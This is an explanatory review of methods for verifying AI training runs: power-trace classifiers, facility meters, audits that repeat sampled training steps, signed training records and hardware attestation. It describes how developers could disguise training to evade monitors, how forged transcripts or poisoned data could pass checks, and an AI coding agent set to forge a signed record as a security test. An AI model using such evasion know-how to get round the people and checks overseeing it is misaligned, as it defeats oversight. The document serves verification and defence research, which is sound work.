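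Users' requests arrive independently, so the power use of the chips serving them doesn't rise and fall together. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 watts in step, their total power swings by 5 megawatts. If their timing is random, most of the swings cancel and the total typically varies by only about 50 kilowatts, because the sum of independent variations grows with the square root of the number of chips. Measurements from real cloud data centres are consistent with this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which simultaneous peaks brought training to within about 3% of the power limit, while serving left about 21% unused.

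### From a trace to a verdict

A classifier usually works on short stretches of a recording, called windows, of perhaps 5 or 30 seconds. Software reduces each window to a few dozen numbers, such as how regularly the power rises and falls and how much of the variation is fast or slow. A common type of classifier, the random forest, then runs these numbers through several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples, ending in a vote for "training" or "not training". If the share of votes for training exceeds a threshold, the classifier flags the window.

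Three figures describe how well this works:

- The detection rate is the share of training windows that the classifier flags. If it flags 960 out of 1,000, the rate is 96%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted windows that it flags. If it flags 10 out of 1,000 windows of ordinary serving, the rate is 1%.
- The delay is the time between the start of training and the alarm.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so the first means little without the second at the same threshold. Researchers also report accuracy, the share of all windows that the classifier labels correctly, but this depends on the mix of work in those windows. If 1% of windows contained training, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

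### Readings from inside the chip

In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. He found no systematic tests against deliberate evasion, and no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers began to fill both gaps within months.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested nine readings that Nvidia chips can already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. All the data came from real chips, but the scale was small. The 1,404 runs, on nine kinds of chip, took about 117 chip-hours in total and used at most eight chips at a time. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised almost half of those. The other runs included chatbots, image generators, physics simulations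 and video rendering.

With 30-second windows, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, for an overall accuracy of 98.2%. When Rahman and Tajdari left one kind of chip out of the labelled examples, accuracy on that chip was still above 99%, so a verifier might not need a new classifier for every new product.

They developed the disguises over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. To estimate how well it would detect an unanticipated disguise, they repeatedly left one family of disguises out of its examples and tested it on that family. Accuracy averaged 92%. In the hardest cases, where the evader had studied the inner workings of an earlier classifier, detection fell to 43–87%. Disguised training on several accelerators was much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, partly because the chips had to exchange data.

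Rahman and Tajdari considered two kinds of evader. A customer that rents chips controls only its own software, so the cloud provider can read the chips directly. A developer that owns the chips controls all the software and could send fake readings. The results hold for that developer only if protected hardware guarantees that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assumed such hardware but did not build it.

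### A probe on the power cable

A verifier that doesn't trust the chip's own readings can attach a probe to its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with one H200 accelerator, running 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which reduced its speed by 28–69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises that were new to it, but only 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a test for the dip in power during the training update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

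These classifiers need examples of training. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead gave a detector only recordings of permitted work: reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The detector flags anything that differs too much from them. The data were again real, 23.4 hours of current from one H200, but the model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson assumed that the developer controlled all the software but could not touch the probe, and did not test a developer that adjusted its disguises in response to the detector.

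The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson required three of five consecutive windows to be flagged before an alarm. He tested this on 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between serving and training, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

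The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of serving, but a test that short is consistent with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour. We therefore know little about how often this monitor would raise false alarms on a busy chip.

The recordings of permitted work are also a weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would soon notice. But if the developer trained a model while inspectors were making the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with known examples of training that closely resemble permitted work. A company that serves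 many models would need recordings of every kind of permitted work, and he did not test how well the method would work in that case.

### A meter for a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 accelerators would be a lot of work. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on the building's supply would be enough, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power traces. For training they used Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, and for serving they used their own model, which they have not checked against real traces. In each simulated data centre, one main job had 90% of the AI workload's peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to tell whether the main job was training or serving.

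The detector looks for training's rhythm of about one cycle per second, which is hard to find because it drifts as chips slow down or warm up. The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then finds the strongest path from frame to frame, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. Training produces a clear path that bends as the rhythm drifts, while serving produces only scattered fluctuations.

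At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even with severe drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. A fairly ordinary meter is enough, as long as it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues assumed an evader who knew the detector and its threshold and controlled everything behind the meter, but could not tamper with the meter. Of eight kinds of disguise, only an extreme form of one hid much of the training. Its most effective version hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but combining a whole day's evidence still caught 87% of these runs. In trials with a very small language model, the disguise required 93% more compute to train the model equally well. Nobody knows yet whether a frontier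 model would need a similar increase.

Batteries could be a bigger problem because they can smooth out the rhythm that the meter relies on. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that uses batteries and filters to protect the electricity grid from the sudden power swings of training. It spreads abrupt changes over tens of seconds, which would remove most of that rhythm. A developer could therefore have a good reason to install equipment that also hides training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, but if the batteries are inside the racks, this means working much closer to the chips. The meter could also raise false alarms, because some permitted work, such as processing large batches of requests, can have a regular cycle.

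### How many alarms would inspectors face?

Suppose a regulator monitors 5,000 machines with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Each machine produces 2,880 30-second windows a day, so the classifier checks 14.4 million windows a day in total. If none of the machines is training and the false-alarm rate is 3.06%, the classifier raises about 440,000 false alarms a day.

Now suppose five of the machines secretly train all day. At a detection rate of 98.9%, they add about 14,000 true alarms, so roughly 97% of all alarms are still false. Most alarms are false even with a good classifier because there are a thousand times as many permitted windows as prohibited ones.

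The regulator could wait for several flagged windows before acting. If it divided each machine's day into groups of five windows and investigated only groups with at least three flags, false alarms would fall to about 790, assuming the errors were independent. At an hour per alarm, investigating them would still occupy about 100 inspectors.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | What the regulator monitors | False alarms per day |
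|---|---|---|
| 3.06% per 30-second window | 5,000 machines | About 440,000 |
| The same, with three flags required out of five and independent errors | 5,000 machines | About 790 |
| One alarm per 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test | 5,000 accelerators | About 13,600 |
| 1% per five-minute window, as in the facility simulation | 100 data centres | About 290 |
| Three per 2,000 days, as in the facility simulation's day-long test | 100 data centres | About one a week |

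The errors would not be independent, because a harmless program that resembles training in one window probably resembles it in the next. Waiting would therefore remove fewer false alarms than calculated. However, inspectors could treat a long series of alarms from one program as a single case. The third row is particularly uncertain, because Kimpson's chip was idle for most of the test. His data cannot rule out 6.3 alarms an hour per accelerator for serving, and at that rate 5,000 accelerators would produce 756,000 alarms a day.

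The day-long test looks much more practical because a large run lasts for weeks, so a verifier looking for one can wait a day for better evidence. Waiting does not help much with short or intermittent training. The rate in the last row also comes from simulated data centres, and real ones may have regular loads that the simulation left out.

### Clearing an alarm without revealing secrets

Nearly all of these alarms would concern permitted work, so a verifier needs a way to clear them that honest developers can accept. Petrie and Aarne describe automated scanning that would analyse the measurements locally, on protected hardware beside the accelerators, and report only the result. Keeping the measurements on site matters most for detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, so a verifier that took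 such recordings away could learn far more than whether the chips were training.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that after a false alarm, the developer could write a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm, instead of showing inspectors the real work. That would show that the classifier makes this kind of mistake, but not that the original work was harmless, so it seems more useful for correcting the classifier than for clearing the developer.

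They also suggest having a language model examine the logs of the chips' programs on secure local hardware, which would give the developer good evidence that the logs stay on site. The model could consider much more than power and timing, and check whether the developer's explanation fits all the records. Petrie and Aarne expect false explanations to be hard to keep consistent across many sources of data. They did not test this, and both sides would have to trust the model's judgement.

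It is also hard to decide whether to publish the classifier, because a developer that has a copy can keep changing a forbidden job until it passes. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, evaders who could inspect the classifier hid up to 94% of their training from it. Keeping the classifier secret is not always possible, though, and Rahman and Tajdari released theirs and invited others to attack it. The facility meter depends less on secrecy, since Kimpson and colleagues assumed from the start that the evader knew how it worked.

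Rahman and Tajdari's results also support rechecking old logs with a newer classifier. Their classifier caught every kind of disguise once its training examples included that kind, so a verifier that discovered a new disguise in 2028 could look for it in logs from 2027.

Logs are harder to store when the sampling rate is high. Nine readings a second come to a few megabytes per chip per day. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 samples a second, which at two bytes each is about 35 gigabytes per chip per day, or 3.5 million gigabytes for 100,000 chips. A verifier could store summaries instead, but they might leave out details that a later classifier would use.

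### From "training" to what was trained

Correctly classifying work as training does not show how much training took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from A100 accelerators to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings, all of which the developer controls. For a cluster with a nominal capacity of 10^25 operations in a given period, power readings alone could not rule out 1.16 × 10^25 hidden operations. The hidden total can exceed the nominal capacity because hidden work might use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions the paper considered, which included repeating the declared work under observation, the limit fell to 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Power is therefore better evidence of the kind of work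 than of the amount, which matters under a rule that allows small training runs but forbids large ones.

Like a compute total, the verdict does not identify the training data. If the model and batch size are the same, the traces will look much alike whatever the text is about. None of these experiments tested whether one dataset could be distinguished from another. Petrie and Aarne think that measurements combined with declared program details might reveal broad features of the method, such as whether a run used reinforcement learning, but this would not show what behaviour the run rewarded. Kimpson's detector flagged a run that discarded every update, so an alarm does not prove that the training changed a model.

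## Can an auditor confirm a declared run by repeating parts of it?

Power readings can show that chips are training a model, but not what data the model is learning from. To learn that, an auditor can ask the developer for a transcript, which is a record of the training data in order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. If the transcript is true, anyone who loads one checkpoint and trains on the listed data should arrive at the next checkpoint, or very close to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor repeats only a sample of it.

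### From ownership disputes to treaties

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed such a check to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to let someone who spreads training over other people's computers confirm that those people did the work. The trainer trains as usual, but logs which data went into each step and saves the weights at intervals. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent a history that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the weights takes at least as much computing as training forwards, so forging a history would save the thief no computing.

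This argument doesn't cover a developer that has broken a rule. Such a developer has a real history to adapt, and it may be willing to pay for a second run's worth of computing to hide what happened in the first. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, took up this harder case, with domestic regulation and international agreements in mind. His scheme ties the transcript to what the chips actually did:

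1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software briefly pauses the work and computes a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. On a large run, these are only a slice of the model.
2. The chip stores the hash where the developer can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. An inspector later picks some chips at random, reads their hashes and checks the chips for tampering.
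4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that passed through exactly those weights.

A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated run would not produce it by accident. Snapshots can also be infrequent. Shavit assumed one per chip every ten days and calculated how many chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The result was 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP by an owner of 100,000 H100s, and 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The design was theoretical, and it left open how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one.

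*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a partial answer called proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to generate the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset would change the entire order, so a developer can't easily design a false dataset that leads to the weights it already has.

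A language model's loss on a text drops right after it trains on that text, then slowly rises again. A verifier can measure the loss on 1% of the data at nearby checkpoints and check whether the drops occur where the transcript implies they should. These tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the training. In experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, they exposed invented checkpoints and transcripts spliced together from two runs.

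The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. To find such data, the verifier has to repeat part of the training. Choi and colleagues conceded that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training would still go undetected. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training, so they can't be hashed in advance.

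Two papers cited by Shavit in 2023 showed that forged transcripts could pass the original proof-of-learning check. In 2026, Su, Yao and colleagues simulated a trainer that secretly nudged a model towards chosen wrong answers, in *OVIG*. The manipulation succeeded in 86% of cases, both when the trainer had to pass a memory test modelled on proof-of-training-data and when there was no test. This suggests that the memory test is no defence against subtle changes to the training steps themselves, though the simulation did not include the full protocol, which would also repeat suspicious stretches of training.

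### An audit step by step

The schemes differ in detail, but a typical audit by repetition goes like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the code, the starting weights and the random seeds by publishing their hashes.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint every so many steps. Each includes the optimizer state, which usually consists of running averages of past gradients that the program uses to size its updates. At the end, the developer commits to the whole series.
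3. The verifier then picks some stretches between checkpoints at random.
4. The developer hands over the data and checkpoints for those stretches, and the verifier checks them against the published hashes.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each stretch, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The verifier also confirms that the series begins with the declared starting weights and ends with the finished model. The verifier has to choose the stretches at random after the developer has made its commitment, because a developer that knew which stretches the verifier would repeat could carry out only those as declared.

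Suppose k steps of the transcript are false, the verifier repeats each step with probability p, and a repeat always exposes a false step. The chance of missing all of them is

(1 − p)^k

| False steps | Chance that all escape, repeating 1% of steps | Chance that all escape, repeating 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | Practically zero |

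The length of the run does not appear in the formula, so an auditor who repeats 1% of the steps is as likely to catch at least one of a thousand false steps in a run of ten million steps as in a run of a hundred thousand. Repeating 1% of the longer run takes more compute.

The formula also assumes that the verifier picks steps independently, which isn't true if it picks whole stretches. A run of a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 has 500 stretches. If the verifier repeats 25 of them, a thousand false steps inside one stretch would go undetected 95% of the time, the same as a single false step. If the false steps were spread over ten stretches, all of them would go undetected about 60% of the time.

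Sampling works for rules that a developer can break only on a large scale. If a developer gave a false account of 10,000 steps in a million-step run, even a 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, unless they were bunched into a few stretches. An auditor can therefore use sampling to check the total compute of a declared run, its share of reinforcement learning, or whether a dataset consisted largely of computer code.

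Repeating parts of a run can't confirm that it followed an absolute rule, such as "this run never used document X" or "nobody planted a backdoor" (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger). A single step could be enough to break the rule about the document, and the auditor might not repeat that step. Backdoors don't get easier to catch this way as models grow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research by Souly and colleagues showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as models get larger. To enforce an absolute rule, a verifier needs evidence about every step, perhaps from signed records or a zero-knowledge proof.

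### Why an honest repeat gives different numbers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Imagine a machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits, but each training step contains an enormous number of such sums, and the chip splits them among many small processors.

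*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 add numbers in different orders and so produce different results from the same model and input. Repeating the work on the same hardware can also change the result. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of around 10^-4 in the gradients between runs of ordinary training code. Fixing the random seed doesn't always prevent this, and AMD's guide for users of its chips, *Determinism and reproducibility*, treats seeded runs and bit-for-bit identical runs as separate goals.

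The differences then build up, because each step starts from slightly different weights. A verifier that repeats a long stretch of training may end up with weights noticeably different from those in an honest developer's checkpoint.

Faults can also cause a mismatch. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes bugs and hardware glitches that silently corrupt large training runs and are discovered only much later. If an auditor repeated a corrupted stretch on a healthy machine, the result would differ even though the developer had reported the run honestly. So a mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the developer cheated.

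### Tolerances, recorded rounding and fixed order

The simplest remedy is to accept small differences. In the version of proof-of-learning that Choi and colleagues adopted, the verifier measures the distance between its own result and the declared checkpoint, then divides it by the average distance the weights moved during the stretch. If the ratio is below a set limit, the stretch passes.

An honest run may not repeat exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. That tolerance leaves room for cheating, and it must be larger when the repeated stretch is longer. Su and colleagues tested a distance check of this kind on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. When the verifier compared results after every step, none of the targeted manipulations went undetected. With 100 steps between checkpoints, 13% did, and with 2,000 steps, all of them did.

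*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method intended to remove the noise. Two chips that reach almost the same value may round it in opposite directions if it lies near the midpoint between two representable numbers. The developer therefore records its rounding decisions so that the auditor can make the same ones. Su and colleagues estimate that this method would add 4.75 times as much computing overhead as theirs and need over 1,100 times as much storage.

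The third remedy is to make every chip add in the same order, using deterministic kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. When the results match bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance and can compare hashes.

Fixing the order rules out some of the faster ways a chip could do the work. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for one set of kernels. It also reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system was deterministic from end to end, so the approach is feasible for a frontier model, at least on the developer's own hardware.

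*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical results on Nvidia graphics cards, Apple computers or ordinary processors. Its developers published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Exact repeatability made matrix multiplication several times slower than in standard training. Partly for this reason, they trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and their model scored lower on benchmarks.

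Determinism could also help auditors check reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab and its collaborators made this kind of training fully reproducible. An auditor could then regenerate the model's answers as well as repeat the updates. The developer still couldn't commit to those answers before training, so Choi and colleagues' defence, which relies on hashing the dataset, would remain unavailable.

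### OVIG: comparing gradients on different chips

OVIG, a system built by Su and colleagues, keeps the tolerance but measures something more informative than distance. It is designed for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting model, data and settings. The company trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records their combined hash on a blockchain. A committee then repeats stretches of the training selected by a random number that becomes available only after the hash is recorded.

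After repeating a stretch of training, a committee member has two versions of the final weights for that stretch, one from the repeat and one from the company. The member computes the gradient for each version on the same batch of data and lists the differences, one for each weight in the trained part of the model. The check sorts these differences and applies a separate limit at each of many points in the list, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. A change concentrated in a few weights has little effect on an overall distance but can stand out among the largest differences.

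To set the limits, Su and colleagues repeated honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recorded the largest differences. They tripled these limits for actual use. On four models, the check caught every case of four common deviations: skipping part of a batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision and altering the data. They also tested a cheater that knew the limits and stayed just inside them. This cheater changed 86–100% of the chosen answers without a check, depending on the model, but none with OVIG, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

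An honest company could still fail an audit, because it loses its payment if even one stretch is rejected. When Su and colleagues reused limits from one setting in another, the check rejected an average of 0.055% of honest stretches, or about a 1.4% chance of failing an audit of 25 stretches. The rate rose to 1.1% in the worst case, where they set the limits on a mathematics dataset and applied them to general instructions. An honest company would then fail about 24% of such audits if errors were independent. Setting new limits for each dataset would be sensible.

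With a committee of five repeating 5% of the run, and 2,000 steps between checkpoints, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation. The long gaps between checkpoints cut storage from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But these figures are for training only 25 million of the model's weights. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B were fully trained and each checkpoint held three four-byte numbers per weight, one checkpoint would take up 4.9 terabytes and 500 would take up about 2,400 terabytes.

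OVIG also relies on penalties because the committee repeats so little of the run. The company pays a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects its work. In Su and colleagues' example, the deposit has to be about $2,400 if the committee repeats 1% of the run and about $490 if it repeats 5%. This may deter a contractor that wants to save money, but a state that wants a forbidden model might be willing to forfeit the deposit. OVIG's customer also chose the training data, whereas a regulator would have to judge whether the developer's declared dataset was acceptable.

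### Training Witnesses: checking during the run

In *Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, Liu and Sharma move the repetition into the developer's own data centre. A checking program runs alongside the training and handles each step as follows:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the update.
2. It records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state afterwards.
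3. It uses a hash of these records to decide whether to repeat the step. In the tests, the chance was 1%.
4. If the step comes up, the program runs the declared update again from the earlier state and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one and moves on to a new signing key.

The choice of which steps to check depends on fingerprints that the developer has already supplied, so the developer can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. The verifier can check the finished chain of records on one core of an ordinary server processor, without any accelerators.

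The program has to fingerprint all the weights at every step, which would be slow with a normal hash. It therefore multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller one, and hashes that. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long per step and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as in ordinary training. A 19% slowdown is close to the 20% that Petrie and Aarne guessed would be a significant burden even with high-level support. The performance tests used at most two accelerators, so they are weak evidence about the overhead on a cluster of thousands.

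A verifier can use the record to check whether the training data included a particular document. For every batch, the program stores a hash of each short run of consecutive tokens (32 in the example code). A verifier that has a copy of the document can hash its passages in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the developer used the passage, and finding no match supports a claim that it didn't. According to Liu and Sharma, a verifier with only the final model can guard against undeclared data, but it also needs the training data to guard against false claims that the developer left something out. The hashes match only identical text, so the search would miss a translation or a paraphrase.

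These answers are reliable only if the developer declared every batch truthfully, and the evidence for that still comes from the 1% of steps that the program repeats. In tests, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run. By the sampling formula, the same amount concentrated in a few steps would be much more likely to go undetected.

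The mathematical guarantee would also be weaker than the simple formula if a developer found a change to the weights that left both the small fingerprint and the optimizer state the same. The program could then detect the change only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affected 1% of the weights, a repeat would expose it only 1% of the time, and a thousand such steps would go undetected with a probability of about 90%. Liu and Sharma searched for changes of this kind in a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint detected all their attempts. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that no such change exists.

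A bigger concern is that the developer controls the machine that runs the checking program. The program signs its records with secret keys, and a developer that extracted them could sign whatever it liked. Liu and Sharma hide the keys inside an obfuscated program, deliberately scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. In a security test, they asked an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a false record that would pass as valid. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe the test as a minimal exercise and not a professional audit. Such a test may be enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a frontier developer or a state could put far more effort into an attack.

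### What the auditor must see

| Scheme | Who repeats the steps | What the verifier receives | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier | All the data, code and checkpoints | Its own machines and tests |
| Shavit | A cluster that both sides trust | Hashes and a verdict | The cluster and the chips' built-in software |
| Su and colleagues | An outside committee | The public task, plus checkpoints for the chosen stretches | An honest majority of the committee |
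| Liu and Sharma | The developer's machines | Signed records, the starting state and the final model | The obfuscated program |

The basic audit requires the developer to hand over nearly everything it would want to keep secret. Shavit proposed a compromise in which the verifier at first receives only hashes of the files. The developer later loads the files themselves onto an isolated cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the chosen stretches of training and reports whether they passed. Both sides would have to agree on the cluster's hardware and software, which would have to be similar enough to the developer's own to reproduce the training.

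The cluster might also have to be large. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, so repeating 1% of that work would take 1,000 H100s about 13 days. Holding just one of the 4.9-terabyte checkpoints in memory would take about 60 H100s. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the developer to repeat a chosen stretch and save checkpoints more often. The verifier could then choose a shorter stretch within it, and repeat the process until the work was small enough to run on its own machines.

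### A true transcript and a hidden run

A true transcript correctly describes the declared run, but it doesn't show that the developer declared every run. The developer may also have trained a forbidden model in another building. Shavit likewise notes that companies that voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts would not thereby prove that they had disclosed every model they trained.

His snapshots close part of this gap. If an inspector finds a hash on a chip and the developer has no matching transcript, something is missing from the declared record. For this to work, developers would have to keep transcripts even for small experiments, because a slice of weights doesn't show how large a run it came from. The snapshots also cover only chips that the verifier knows about and that have the logging software.

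A developer can also hide training before or after the declared run. Liu and Sharma allow a run to start from an existing model, and their records contain no evidence of how that model was made. A verifier could require the developer to start from random weights generated from a published seed, or to supply a transcript for the earlier model too. The verifier would also have to compare the last checkpoint with the model the developer actually uses, because further training after that checkpoint would not invalidate the transcript.

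## What do signed records and monitoring hardware add?

Liu and Sharma's signed records depend on keys stored on the developer's machine. Other schemes try to keep the keys out of the developer's reach by having an outside training service hold them, having the manufacturer build them into the chips, or storing them in a separate device that monitors the chips. Most of these schemes avoid repeating any training, but the verifier has to trust whoever built or runs the equipment.

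### What a signed record ties together

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six kinds of facts about training that a developer could record and sign:

- **Data:** the names, versions and hashes of the datasets, and how the developer sampled from them
- **Code:** the training scripts and their exact version
- **Software environment:** the libraries and system image
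- **Settings:** the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds
- **Machines:** the type of accelerator and the driver versions
- **The run itself:** start and end times, a hash of the logs and a hash of the finished model

The record includes a hash of the finished model, so anyone who downloads the model can hash it and confirm that the record belongs to that exact file, not to another model with the same name. Tan and colleagues propose that companies check such records automatically before admitting an outside model, and quarantine or block any model without good evidence. They have not yet tested this, and they do not expect it to catch subtle backdoors.

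A record contains only what its signer put in it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 licensed books and 50 pirated ones, then signs a record that lists only the licensed books. An auditor can confirm that the signature is valid, that the hashes match the licensed books and that the model is the right one. The record is still false because it omits the pirated books, but the checks prove that the developer made this claim and that nobody has altered it since, which could be useful in a lawsuit.

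One remedy is to have someone else do the training and sign the record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this, described in *AIBoMGen*. A customer uploads a starting model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model in a fixed workflow, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting "AI bill of materials". The developer in the example could not omit the pirated books from this record, because the platform hashes the files it trains on.

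Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was 3% of a 13-second job and less than 0.2% of a four-minute one. These were small jobs on a single consumer graphics card. The platform supports only a few pre-approved kinds of training on tables and images, and customers can't run their own code because they could use it to falsify the record. Few frontier developers could accept this restriction, because they change their training code constantly.

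The platform also doesn't evaluate the content of the data. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that it would accept and sign a deliberately poisoned dataset in a valid format. If the developer labelled all 1,050 books as licensed, the label would be wrong even though the hashes were correct.

### From a chip's key to a statement about code

Hardware attestation is meant to let developers run their own code without having to be trusted to report it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Using such environments to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the process for the company's Blackwell accelerators. In outline, attestation works like this:

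1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the accelerator, where no software can read it. The company vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, a feature called secure boot allows the accelerator to load only firmware (its lowest-level software) that the manufacturer has signed.
3. The CPU hashes the software that starts in the protected environment and signs the result. The accelerator signs a report on its own state.
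4. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the reported values with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the owner of the data or model releases the keys that decrypt it.

These steps cover the software present at startup. Petrie and Aarne describe an approach by the company EQTY Lab that extends to the training. The hardware keys also certify a temporary session key, which then signs a record of any code or data the machine loads later. An auditor can trace a dataset's hash to the session key, then to the keys in the chips, and finally to the manufacturers.

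Suppose the approved software hashes every file before training on it. The developer would have to change that software to hide the 50 pirated books, and the software's hash would no longer match the approved list. The auditor still needs the files to find out what the hashes refer to, and someone has to read the software to confirm that it logs everything. The developer could also train on the pirated books on another machine without logging. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that such software can verify how a developer used its hardware but can't enforce a rule.

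### How many chips can one protected environment cover?

Support for protecting more than one accelerator at a time is recent. NVIDIA's older H100 and H200 have a mode for several accelerators in one server, but NVIDIA states that this mode leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic for up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA requires the operator to assign all the accelerators in a server to the same protected environment.

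The next step is to protect a whole rack. According to a comparison by NVIDIA, its Vera CPU supports confidential computing, which the older Grace CPU lacks. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack places 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start offering the platform in the second half of 2026, and NVIDIA describes the platform's chips as in full production.

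A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would still need nearly 1,400 of these racks. In a June talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's approach to protecting several machines at once. They listed open problems including inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards, and the difficulty of proving that many separately signed statements come from the parts of one particular system. Without that proof, a genuine statement from one chip could be used in place of a statement from another.

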